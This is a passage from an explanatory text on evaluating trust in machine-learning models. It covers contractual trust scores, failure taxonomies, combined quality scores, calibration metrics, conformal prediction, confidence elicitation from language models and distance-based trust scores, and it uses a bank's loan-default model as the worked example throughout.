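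Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so the 86 per cent figure does not predict how often these models fail in everyday use. They also have no comparable figure for people. Their volunteers answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, but each volunteer tried a question only once and did not see the variants.

How consistent the language model needs to be depends on how the bank uses it. If an officer checks each summary against the application file, a model that is usually right may save her time. If the bank feeds the summaries directly into the model that predicts defaults, an occasional misread income could go unnoticed and lead to a bad loan.

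### The probability that a model will keep its contract

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, proposes a way to bring different kinds of evidence together. His contractual trustworthiness score is a person's estimate of how likely a model is to keep a contract, given what they know about its behaviour. In slightly simplified notation, it is

*P*(*S*(*f*, *T*, *D*) = 1 | *B*)

Here *f* is the model, *T* is the set of tasks in the contract and *D* is the range of cases it covers. The function *S* equals 1 if the model succeeds on the contract and 0 if it fails, and *B* is the evidence.

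Shen defines a behaviour certificate as an item of evidence together with the conclusion someone draws from it. For example, the evidence might be that a model was right on 90 of 100 past car loans, and the conclusion that it will be right on about 90 per cent of future ones. He suggests rating certificates from 1 to 5 on whether the conclusion follows, how relevant it is to the contract and how easily people can understand it. Developers of early medical models often drew conclusions that didn't follow, testing a model on one hospital's patients and concluding that it would work at another.

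Suppose the contract requires the model to be right for at least 85 per cent of salaried applicants for car loans. The officer starts with no opinion, so she treats every accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. She then learns that the model was right on 90 of 100 test loans. If those loans are representative of future ones, the rules of probability give a score of 0.91. With 900 right out of 1,000, the score would be above 0.999.

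But suppose she is only 80 per cent sure that the test loans are representative, and thinks the model has a 50 per cent chance of keeping the contract if they are not. Her score after the smaller test is 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.83. After the larger test it is 0.90, and an even larger test of the same kind could not raise it further. To raise it, she would need evidence about the testing scheme, such as how the bank chose the loans.

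The formula specifies what to estimate but not how to turn varied evidence into a number. The officer's 80 per cent is a judgement, and a colleague could reasonably choose 60.

### Running a model or understanding it

Shen also asks how much access to a model people need before they can judge it. He describes four levels of access. At the first, people do not know the model exists. At the second, they know about it but can run it only in a limited way. At the third, they can run it whenever they like on any input, and at the fourth, they can also understand its inner workings. In his paper's subtitle, he claims that running the model as a black box, without seeing inside, is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that understanding it is neither.

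The case for sufficiency is that contracts concern behaviour, which people can observe by running the model. Patients with new pacemakers, for example, check their pulse at first and gradually come to trust the device without learning how it works. A loan officer, however, can enter any applicant and see the prediction, but she cannot find out whether that person would have repaid, and the contract concerns whether the predictions are right. Shen accepts that people often have to infer a model's behaviour from substitute data, and that this can take enormous effort, so his claim holds in principle more than in practice.

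Shen's claim of necessity is weaker than the subtitle suggests. He concedes that knowledge of a model's inner workings can be enough if the model and the contract are simple. An officer who can read the five weights in a small model can confirm, without running it, that more debt always raises the predicted risk. For complex systems, Shen argues that people also need to see results. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about some of his own code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

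According to Jacovi and colleagues, intrinsic trust requires that a person understand the model's real reasoning and that this reasoning match the person's idea of good reasoning. A newcomer to banking could follow every branch of a small decision tree and still not know whether its rules were sensible. With more complex models, people often depend on simplified explanations, which may misrepresent the model. Shen also cites research in which people were worse at correcting a model's mistakes when they could see inside it.

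Understanding how a model works is most useful for finding faults. Shen describes an image classifier that used spoons to identify pictures of chocolate sauce, which suggests that it will miss sauce without a spoon. An officer who sees that the loan default model gives weight to the branch where a customer applied can predict trouble when the bank merges its branches. A test on past loans would not reveal this problem, because the merger has not happened yet. Sensible-looking weights are much weaker evidence of accuracy than suspect weights are of a fault, so the bank would still need to test the model.

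Some contracts also require explanations. Shen notes that under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders who refuse credit must identify the main factors behind the applicant's score. A lender could be unable to identify these factors even if its model predicted defaults perfectly.

### Four points where an analysis can fail

A bad result does not show where the problem is. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) divides an analysis into four steps, each of which can fail.

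| Step | Possible failure in the loan model |
|---|---|
| **Choosing data to represent the real-world goal** | The data covers only people to whom the bank lent. |
| **Turning the goal into a mathematical problem** | The model minimises the number of errors, although a default costs the bank more than a missed customer. |
| **Choosing an algorithm to solve the problem** | The algorithm stops before it finds the best weights. |
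| **Writing code to run the algorithm** | A bug treats monthly income as annual income. |

One of Broderick and colleagues' examples is an analysis that combined randomised trials from seven countries to assess whether microcredit (small loans in developing countries) helps people. At the first step, all seven trials measured business profits but only five measured household consumption, and researchers had to decide whether a family's goats counted as consumption or investment. At the second step, the analysis estimated the average benefit, which can be positive even if only a few people gain and others lose. Broderick and colleagues also found that the estimated average effects were sensitive to removing less than 1 per cent of the data. A bank could check its model for the same sensitivity before extending it to new customers.

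Their other example, *The Economist*'s forecast of the 2020 US presidential election, shows the value of outside review. The team published its code and data, and readers found problems that the team traced to bugs and flaws in the model. Months before the vote, the forecast gave Joe Biden a more than 90 per cent chance of winning. The team thought this was too confident, so it revised the model and published a correction. The final forecast was right in 48 of 50 states, but Biden did worse than predicted in almost every state.

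A test on past loans checks the last three steps together, if the metric suits the bank's goal. It can miss an error in preparing the data if the same error affects both the training and the test loans. For example, if a script deletes every record without a closing date, both sets lose the borrowers who are still behind on their payments, and the model looks better than it is. According to Broderick and colleagues, NASA's sensors were good enough to detect ozone loss, but a side effect of its data processing kept NASA from detecting it for much of the 1970s and 1980s.

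### Combining several scores

A bank usually needs its model to satisfy several contracts at once. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) describes a method from Confiance.ai, a French research programme. Evaluators arrange the qualities they want in a tree, in which broad qualities such as ethics branch into specific ones such as fairness. They choose a measurement for each specific quality, convert the results to a scale from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully satisfied), and combine them into an overall score.

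Some qualities are much easier to measure than others. McCormack and Bendechache (2024) found in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that fairness has the most developed metrics, many of which compare a model's results between groups. Evaluators can test robustness by making small changes to an input, such as adding £10 to an applicant's income, and checking whether the answer changes. *Towards a Better Understanding of Evaluating Trustworthiness in AI Systems* (Kemmerzell, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025) surveys metrics for these and other qualities and links them to stages in a model's development and use.

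Evaluators often measure privacy with epsilon, which comes from a technique called differential privacy. Developers add randomness to a system so that its outputs reveal little about any one person in the data. A lower epsilon means more randomness and better privacy, but usually lower accuracy. Epsilon has no natural maximum, so evaluators must decide which value corresponds to a score such as 0.8 on the common scale.

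Transparency has few numerical metrics. In *Ethical AI Governance* (2024), McCormack and Bendechache describe an index in which developers use a questionnaire to score their own systems on 100 indicators. Self-assessment is common across the field, and it gives companies an opportunity to overrate their own systems. Some researchers instead ask users how much they trust a system and treat the answers as a measure of its transparency. Those answers reflect users' attitudes, so a more attractive interface could raise the score without making the system more transparent.

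Combining the scores hides where a model is weak. Suppose the bank compares two models and gives the four qualities equal weight.

| | Fairness | Robustness | Privacy | Transparency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| **Model B** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The two models have equal averages, although model A may be too unfair for the bank to use. The result also depends on who chooses the weights. An applicant who gave fairness a weight of 0.7 and the other qualities 0.1 each would score model A at 0.48 and model B at 0.75.

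Mattioli and colleagues add that a weighted sum treats the qualities as independent, when they often interact. The bank might think that fairness matters little if nobody can verify it, and that transparency matters little if it reveals unfair treatment. They suggest the Choquet integral, a formula that gives weights to combinations of qualities as well as to single ones. If fairness and transparency each have a weight of 0.2 alone and 1 together, the combined score is the lower of the two scores plus 0.2 times the difference between them. Model A then scores 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.42, instead of the average of 0.6, and model B stays at 0.75.

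This formula handles interactions better, but someone still has to choose the weights, and the single number does not show which contract the model would break. A radar chart, which plots each quality on its own axis, keeps the separate scores visible but does not show how they interact. The bank could avoid the worst errors by setting a minimum for each quality before it calculates a total. A minimum of 0.6, for example, would rule out model A.

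## Measuring whether a model's uncertainty can be relied on

A model can meet every minimum the bank sets and still be wrong about the next applicant. A confidence attached to each prediction might warn the officer, who could then follow the predictions most likely to be right and study the other files herself. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes two uses for such confidences. A system can pass its least certain cases to a person, or it can stop when a mistake would be expensive, as when a factory robot might damage a car.

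Confidence helps only if it is accurate. In the repaired study, a default costs the officer 50p and a wrong refusal costs 10p, so lending is cheaper on average when the probability of default is below one in six. An officer who sees a probability of 12 per cent should therefore lend. But if 20 in 100 applicants with that score default, lending costs her 10p on average and refusing costs 8p.

*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a diagnostic system that refers a case to a doctor whenever it estimates the chance of a mistake at more than 5 per cent. If its confidence is too low, the doctor spends time on cases that the system had right, and if it is too high, some patients get the wrong treatment.

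### Calibration error

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence *p*, a share *p* of its predictions at that confidence are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, express this as a conditional probability:

*P*(prediction is right | confidence = *p*) = *p*

No finite test can check this for every value of *p*, because few predictions share exactly the same confidence. Evaluators therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between the two, with larger bins counting for more:

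ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *n*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here *n* is the number of predictions and *n*ᵢ is the number in bin *i*. Suppose the default model makes 100 predictions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of predictions × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| **0.6** | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

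The ECE is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. The model is overconfident in the upper row and underconfident in the lower one. If the evaluator put all 100 predictions in one bin, these errors would partly cancel. The average confidence would be 0.78, the accuracy 0.74 and the ECE 0.04. Published studies use different numbers of bins, often between 5 and 15, so their ECE figures are not strictly comparable.

Confidence scores can have a low ECE without being useful. Suppose a second model makes the same 100 predictions but always reports a confidence of 0.74, its average accuracy. Its ECE is zero, but the officer cannot use its confidence to tell the 74 right answers from the 26 wrong ones.

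Mariya (2026) tested two small open language models on medical exam questions in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*. After a standard correction, Jais-adapted-7B-chat had a low expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042 on the Arabic questions. But it answered only 31 per cent of them correctly, and 98 per cent of its confidences fell into two bins around 0.3. Its confidence was accurate on average but gave almost no information about whether any particular answer was right.

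### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score does not need bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *p* and the result *y*, which is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (1 / *n*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. For the 100 loan predictions, the score is (48 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81 + 26 × 0.16 + 14 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.194.

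A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. Suppose a prediction has a 0.8 chance of being right and the model reports *p*. Its expected Brier score is 0.8(1 − *p*)² + 0.2*p*², which equals (*p* − 0.8)² + 0.16 and is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* is 0.8. If the rule used the absolute difference instead of the square, the expected score would be 0.8 − 0.6*p*, which is lowest when *p* is 1, so the rule would reward overconfidence.

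ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, which is why a model can get a perfect ECE by always reporting its average accuracy. They also describe how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

In this formula, uncertainty measures how mixed the results are overall. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each confidence group differs from the average, so higher is better. Reliability is a squared calibration error, so lower is better despite its name.

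| | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model (0.9 and 0.6)** | 0.1924 | 0.0054 | 0.0070 | 0.1940 |
| **Always 0.74** | 0.1924 | 0 | 0 | 0.1924 |
| **Corrected model (0.8 and 0.65)** | 0.1924 | 0.0054 | 0 | 0.1870 |

The original model separates better predictions from worse ones, but its calibration error outweighs that advantage, so it scores slightly worse than the model that always reports 0.74. Once the bank corrects the two confidence levels to match their accuracy, the original model scores best.

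The other common proper rule is negative log-likelihood, which is −ln of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. It penalises extreme confidence in a wrong answer more heavily than the Brier score does. If a model gives a wrong answer, raising its confidence from 0.99 to 0.9999 doubles the negative log-likelihood from 4.6 to 9.2, while the Brier penalty rises only from 0.98 to just under 1. Ovadia and colleagues note that negative log-likelihood can overemphasise such extreme cases. They also note that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events, which matters for a bank with few defaults.

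### Selective prediction

With selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is high enough and leaves the other cases to someone else. The share of cases it answers is its coverage. The original loan model is wrong on 26 per cent of all applicants. If it answers only the 60 cases with 0.9 confidence, it is wrong on 12 of them, so its error rate falls to 20 per cent at 60 per cent coverage.

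The officer still has to decide the other 40 cases. The model would have been right on 26 of them, so the bank makes fewer mistakes only if she is right on more than 26.

Selective prediction depends on how confidence ranks the answers, not on calibration. Correcting the confidence values from 0.9 to 0.8 and from 0.6 to 0.65 would leave the same 60 cases ranked highest. A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for the model that always reports 0.74 and about 0.59 for the original model, which ranks its answers only a little better than chance.

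Mariya's results show how much the ranking matters. The better of the two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had an AUROC of 0.734 on English questions. It was wrong on 43.9 per cent of the whole test, but on only 9.8 per cent of the fifth of questions where it most clearly preferred one option. Relying on it only for that fifth would have left the other four fifths for someone else to answer. Jais had an AUROC of 0.579 in Arabic, despite its low ECE.

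### Overconfident networks and changing data

Calibration became a prominent concern in deep learning after Guo and colleagues compared older and newer neural networks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a small network of an older design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A network with 110 layers was more accurate but far too confident, with an ECE of 16.53 per cent. Larger networks tended to be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues suggested that once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, further training lowers its training loss mainly by raising its confidence, but they did not claim to have shown that this was the cause.

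They also found that a simple correction, temperature scaling, worked better than most of the complicated ones. The developer divides the score *z* by a single number, the temperature *T*, before converting it into a probability. With a temperature of 2, a score of −2 becomes −1, and the predicted probability of default rises from 0.12 to 0.27. The developer chooses *T* using data held out from training. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the large network's ECE from 16.53 to 1.26 per cent without changing which class it predicted for any image.

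A single temperature cannot correct every kind of error, however. In the loan example, a temperature of about 1.6 would lower the confidence of 0.9 to 0.8, matching that group's accuracy, but it would also lower 0.6 to 0.56, further from that group's accuracy of 0.65. The ECE would fall from 0.08 to about 0.03 even though calibration would worsen for the less certain predictions.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the most recent image classifiers were among the best calibrated. Neither size nor the amount of training fully explained the differences between models, and the paper suggests that a network's design matters a great deal. An evaluator therefore has to measure a model's calibration rather than infer it from the model's age or accuracy.

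A measurement on one set of data may not hold for another. Ovadia and colleagues trained image classifiers and then tested them on pictures with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of severity. As the distortion grew, accuracy and calibration got worse for every method they tried. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted pictures but much less well on heavily distorted ones. They also tested models that predict clicks on advertisements, randomly replacing some of the categories in the data to imitate change over time. In this test, the model with temperature scaling got a worse Brier score than the uncorrected one.

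A bank that corrected its model before interest rates rose could have the same problem, and it could not choose a new temperature until it knew which recent borrowers had defaulted.

### Estimating epistemic uncertainty

A single predicted probability does not separate epistemic uncertainty from chance in the outcome, but an ensemble can help. A bank, for example, can train several models on the same loans, each from different random starting weights, and average their predictions. The models should agree where data are plentiful but may disagree where data are sparse, because many patterns fit sparse data.

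Suppose five models give a salaried applicant default probabilities of 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. They give a freelance musician 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Both averages are 0.5, but only the musician's case shows much epistemic uncertainty.

Evaluators can quantify this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. They take the entropy of the average prediction and subtract the average entropy of the five separate predictions. The result, known as mutual information, estimates epistemic uncertainty. For the musician, it is 1 − 0.74 = 0.26 bits. For the salaried applicant, it is nearly zero, because each model gives a probability close to 50%.

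Bayesian methods start from a range of possible models. The developer gives each possible setting of the weights a probability before seeing the data, updates it according to how well that setting explains the data, and averages the predictions of all the settings. As Bhatt and colleagues write it, the updated probability of weights *w* given data *D* is proportional to *P*(*D* | *w*) × *P*(*w*), and the prediction for a new case *x* is

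*P*(*y* | *x*) = ∫ *P*(*y* | *x*, *w*) *P*(*w* | *D*) d*w*

Suppose there are only two possible models. In one, 10 per cent of freelance musicians default, and in the other 40 per cent do. The bank starts by treating them as equally likely, which gives a predicted default probability of 0.25. After three musicians repay, the first model has a probability of 0.77 and the prediction falls to 0.17. After 20 loans with two defaults, the first model has a probability of 0.99 and the prediction is 0.10. By then almost all of the epistemic uncertainty has gone, although one musician in ten still defaults.

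A neural network has too many possible settings to do this calculation exactly, so developers approximate it. In variational inference, they look for a simple probability distribution over the weights that is close to the true one. With Monte Carlo dropout, they repeat the prediction many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, to see how much the answer varies. Bhatt and colleagues note that closer approximations tend to need more computing power.

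Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles did best in most of their tests, and that an ensemble of five models gave most of the benefit. Variational inference did better on handwritten digits, but they found it hard to get working on larger problems. Training and running five networks takes a lot of compute, though probably not for a small default model.

Agreement within an ensemble is weaker evidence than disagreement. If the bank trains all five models only on people it lent to, they may all learn the same pattern and wrongly apply it to the kind of applicant the bank used to refuse. Their agreement would then make wrong predictions look reliable.

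### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. The bank could use split conformal prediction, the usual version, as follows.

1. It chooses an acceptable error rate, here 10 per cent.
2. It sets aside 99 past loans that the model did not see in training.
3. For each loan, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a borrower repaid and the model gave repayment a probability of 0.88, the loan's score is 0.12.
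4. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this score is 0.7.
5. For a new applicant, it includes every outcome that would score 0.7 or less, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 0.3.

An applicant with a default probability of 0.12 gets the set "repay". One with a default probability of 0.45 gets "repay or default", which means the officer cannot use the model to rule out either outcome at the chosen error rate.

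If the new applicant is like the 99 earlier borrowers, the set is guaranteed to have at least a 90 per cent chance of containing the true outcome. The set contains the true outcome whenever the new score is among the lowest 90 of the 100 scores. Since the new score is equally likely to have any rank, the chance of this is at least 90 per cent.

The argument requires the 99 loans and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. A rise in interest rates would break this assumption, because the newest loan would be more likely than the others to have a high score. The assumption would also fail if the bank calculated the cut-off only from people it had lent to and then used the sets for everyone who applies.

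The method does not require the model to be good. In Mariya's tests, the share of sets that contained the right answer was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 combinations of model, language and settings. But with a target of 90 per cent, the sets for Jais in Arabic contained 89 per cent of the options on average, and two thirds of the sets contained every option. Picking 90 per cent of the options at random would have met the same target. The sets for Qwen in English were more useful, with 63 per cent of the options on average. A conformal method can therefore meet its target while giving the user almost no information, so an evaluator should report the size of the sets as well as how often they contain the right answer.

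The guarantee also holds only on average across all applicants. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 applicants are salaried and 100 are self-employed. The sets contain the true outcome for 846 of the salaried applicants (94 per cent) but only 54 of the self-employed (54 per cent). Together that is 900 out of 1,000, which meets the 90 per cent guarantee. The bank can calculate a separate cut-off for each group if it has enough past loans, but each applicant belongs to many groups. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind for every individual case without further assumptions about the data.

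The officer could also misread a set with only one outcome. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 applicants get the set "repay or default", which is always right, and the other 600 get a single outcome. For 900 of the 1,000 sets to be right, only 500 of the single outcomes need to be right, or 83 per cent. An officer who thought "repay" meant a 90 per cent chance of repayment would be too optimistic about the cases where the model seems most certain.

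### Getting a confidence from a language model

A loan-default model produces a probability with each prediction. Evaluators have three main ways to get a confidence from a language model, which produces text. Suppose the bank asks a language model whether an applicant's file mentions a missed payment.

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The evaluator can read these probabilities to check how much the model gave to "yes". This takes only one run, but many companies do not give users access to the probabilities. The result also depends on which answer formats the evaluator counts. Jais often answered Mariya's Arabic questions with an Arabic letter instead of A, B, C or D. When she counted only the Latin letters, she captured less than half of the probability, and the model's apparent answer changed for 35 per cent of the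 questions.

Alternatively, the evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, but the number is generated text and may reflect the wording of the request. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion weights, state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones considerably better than their stated confidence does. The paper also cites earlier work in which models trained on human feedback stated confidence that was too high but better calibrated than their token probabilities. These findings are compatible because separating right answers from wrong ones requires only that confidence rank them correctly, while calibration requires that it match how often the model is right.

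An evaluator can combine the two methods. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that writes its confidence as a decimal. The evaluator averages the midpoints of the ranges for each digit that could follow "0.", weighting each midpoint by the digit's probability. If 8 and 9 each have a probability of one half, the confidence is half of 0.85 plus half of 0.95, or 0.90.

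The evaluator can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If 40 of 50 answers are "yes", the agreement is 0.8. This method needs no special access, but it takes 50 times as much computation as asking once, and a model can repeat the same mistake.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined how often a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, using 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The questions came partly from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80 per cent agreement in 77 per cent of the GPQA results, and its majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level in 62 per cent of results, and its majority answer was wrong in 36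 per cent of those. The larger model was more consistent but no more accurate. Asking models from different companies does not fully solve the problem, because some GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than expected by chance.

Ding also compared the three approaches on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. For token probability, he used the probability the model assigned to its own answer being true.

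| Source of confidence | Rank correlation with being right | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| **Stated confidence** | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| **Token probability** | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| **All three combined** | 0.30 | 0.13 |

With only 50 questions, the differences between the three separate methods could easily be due to chance. The model also gave a usable stated confidence for only 39 of the questions. The combined measure had a much lower ECE but ranked the answers no better than agreement alone.

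### How well calibrated recent language models are

Most recent tests use stated confidence, because it is available for every model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Some required spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic or recall of particular words in well-known books. Others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model gave an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 per cent that it was right. A model that guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25 per cent would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

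| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview** | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| **Human volunteer** | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| **GPT-5 (standard effort)** | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than someone would by guessing at random and accurately stating their chance of being right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, although it was newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it had given the same answers but always stated 55 per cent confidence, its Brier score would have improved from 0.367 to about 0.25. The best models matched the human volunteer, but there was only one volunteer, who had one minute per question.

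Calibration looks worse on harder questions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in October 2026 on 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, which combines text and images. All eight were overconfident. The gap between average confidence and accuracy ranged from 10.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5, which had an ECE of 0.108, to 59.6 points.

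The same stated confidence can also mean different things from different models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98 per cent, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84 per cent. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97 per cent of the time, but its average stated confidence was only 89 per cent. The quiz had 34 underlying questions, and Sánchez works for a company in the field, so the result is best read as an illustration.

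Many users see a model's confidence expressed in words rather than numbers. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had models answer exam questions in five languages, using phrases such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure". When GPT-4o used strongly confident wording, it was wrong 15 per cent of the time, ranging from 11 per cent in English to 18 per cent in Mandarin. Its overall error rate was about 22 per cent, so its strongly confident answers were somewhat more reliable than its answers in general, but they were wrong much more often than near-certainty implies. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B was wrong in 49 per cent of its strongly confident answers.

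A model's probabilities can be very poorly calibrated and still rank problems usefully. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50 per cent chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), they report the results for the 87 that turned out to be open and clearly stated. The model's probabilities implied that it would resolve about 54 of these, but it resolved nine. Its ECE was 0.513 and its AUROC was 0.714. It resolved four of the 17 conjectures to which it had given a probability of at least 0.75, and five of the other 70. The ranking would help a mathematician choose which conjectures to try first, although the probabilities themselves were much too high to rely on.

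The design probably made the overconfidence look worse. The model chose problems where its estimates were high, which tends to favor overestimates. The probabilities were also forecasts about work the model had not yet done, which differ from confidence in a finished answer.

Training may contribute to overconfidence. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, notes that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. It proposes rewarding a model for predicting how often it will answer a question correctly, with a proper scoring rule to remove the incentive to exaggerate. *On the Pitfalls* tested a different kind of extra training. When the evaluators combined stated confidence with agreement, the training cut ECE from 0.176 to 0.097 on questions similar to the training data,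 and from 0.305 to 0.182 on other questions. Even after training, the error on unfamiliar questions was slightly larger than the original error on familiar ones.

A bank can use a language model's stated confidence to check its work more efficiently, even if that confidence is miscalibrated. Choi and colleagues grouped answers by stated confidence, checked a random sample from each group, and weighted each group's result by its size. This gives an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy even if the confidence figures are wrong, because they are used only to form the groups. For GPT-5.5, which answered 80.5 per cent of a set of exam questions correctly, checking 200 answers gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points when each group was sampled in proportion to its size. Sampling the same number from every group gave 4.6 points, because most answers had high confidence and too many of the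 checks went to the small groups. A simple random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so proportional sampling by confidence reduced the error only slightly.

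## Formulas that give a prediction or a model a trust score

A model computes its predictions and its confidence in them from the same weights, so a flaw in the weights can make both wrong. Researchers have therefore proposed formulas that use other information, such as similar past cases, the record of right and wrong answers, or the quality of the training data. Many call the result a trust score, though the formulas don't take anyone's attitude into account, unlike methods that estimate a user's trust as the user works. The name also covers multi-criteria assessments such as the FRIES Trust Score in *Benchmarking Trust*, by Rutinowski, Klüttermann and colleagues, which combines ratings for fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety.

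### Distance to past cases

Suppose a model predicts that an applicant will repay a loan. A loan officer could check this by finding the most similar past borrowers and seeing whether they repaid. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) turns this kind of check into a number, the Trust Score. It requires past cases with known outcomes, but no access to the model's inner workings.

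The developer first sorts the past cases into classes, here borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted. From each class she drops a chosen fraction of outliers, the cases that lie farthest from their neighbours in the same class. She then calculates

Trust Score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

where the distance to a class is the distance to its nearest remaining member. A score above 1 means that the most similar past case supports the prediction.

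For example, an applicant earns £30,000 and owes £10,000. The bank measures both amounts in tens of thousands of pounds. The nearest borrower who repaid earned £33,000 and owed £6,000, so his distance from the applicant is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The nearest defaulter earned £30,000 and owed £12,000, a distance of 0.2, but he was unlike all the other defaulters, so the developer drops him as an outlier. The next defaulter earned £20,000 and owed £10,000, a distance of 1. The score is therefore 1 / 0.5 = 2. Had the developer kept the outlier, that one borrower would have lowered the score to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and made the prediction look doubtful.

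Jiang and colleagues tested whether predictions with high Trust Scores tended to be right and those with low scores wrong. On five small benchmark datasets, with three kinds of classifier, the Trust Score identified both right and wrong predictions more precisely than the classifier's own confidence did. Its advantage shrank as they trained a network to higher accuracy. On larger image datasets it offered little or no improvement, and they call its performance on CIFAR-100 "essentially a negative result".

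One likely reason is that distances become less informative when each case has many features. Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *TRUST*, point out that in a space with very many dimensions, random points on a sphere lie almost at right angles to one another. If the sphere has a radius of 1, nearly every pair is about 1.41 apart, so the ratio of two such distances is close to 1. Their own score uses the features that a network computes from an image. They expect training cases to form small, well-separated clusters in the space of these features. They alter the image slightly until the network is almost certain of its prediction, then measure the angle between the features of the two versions. Accuracy rose steadily as they discarded the lowest-scoring cases. However, if the network was already nearly certain of a wrong prediction, the image would need little alteration, so the score could probably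 miss the error.

Distances can mislead even with two features. If the bank measured debts in thousands of pounds but left income in tens of thousands, the distances to the same two borrowers would be about 4 and 1, and the score would fall from 2 to 0.25 without any change in the applicant. The ratio also does not reflect how far away the past cases are. An applicant at a distance of 50 from the nearest borrower who repaid and 100 from the nearest defaulter would also score 2, despite resembling nobody in the bank's records.

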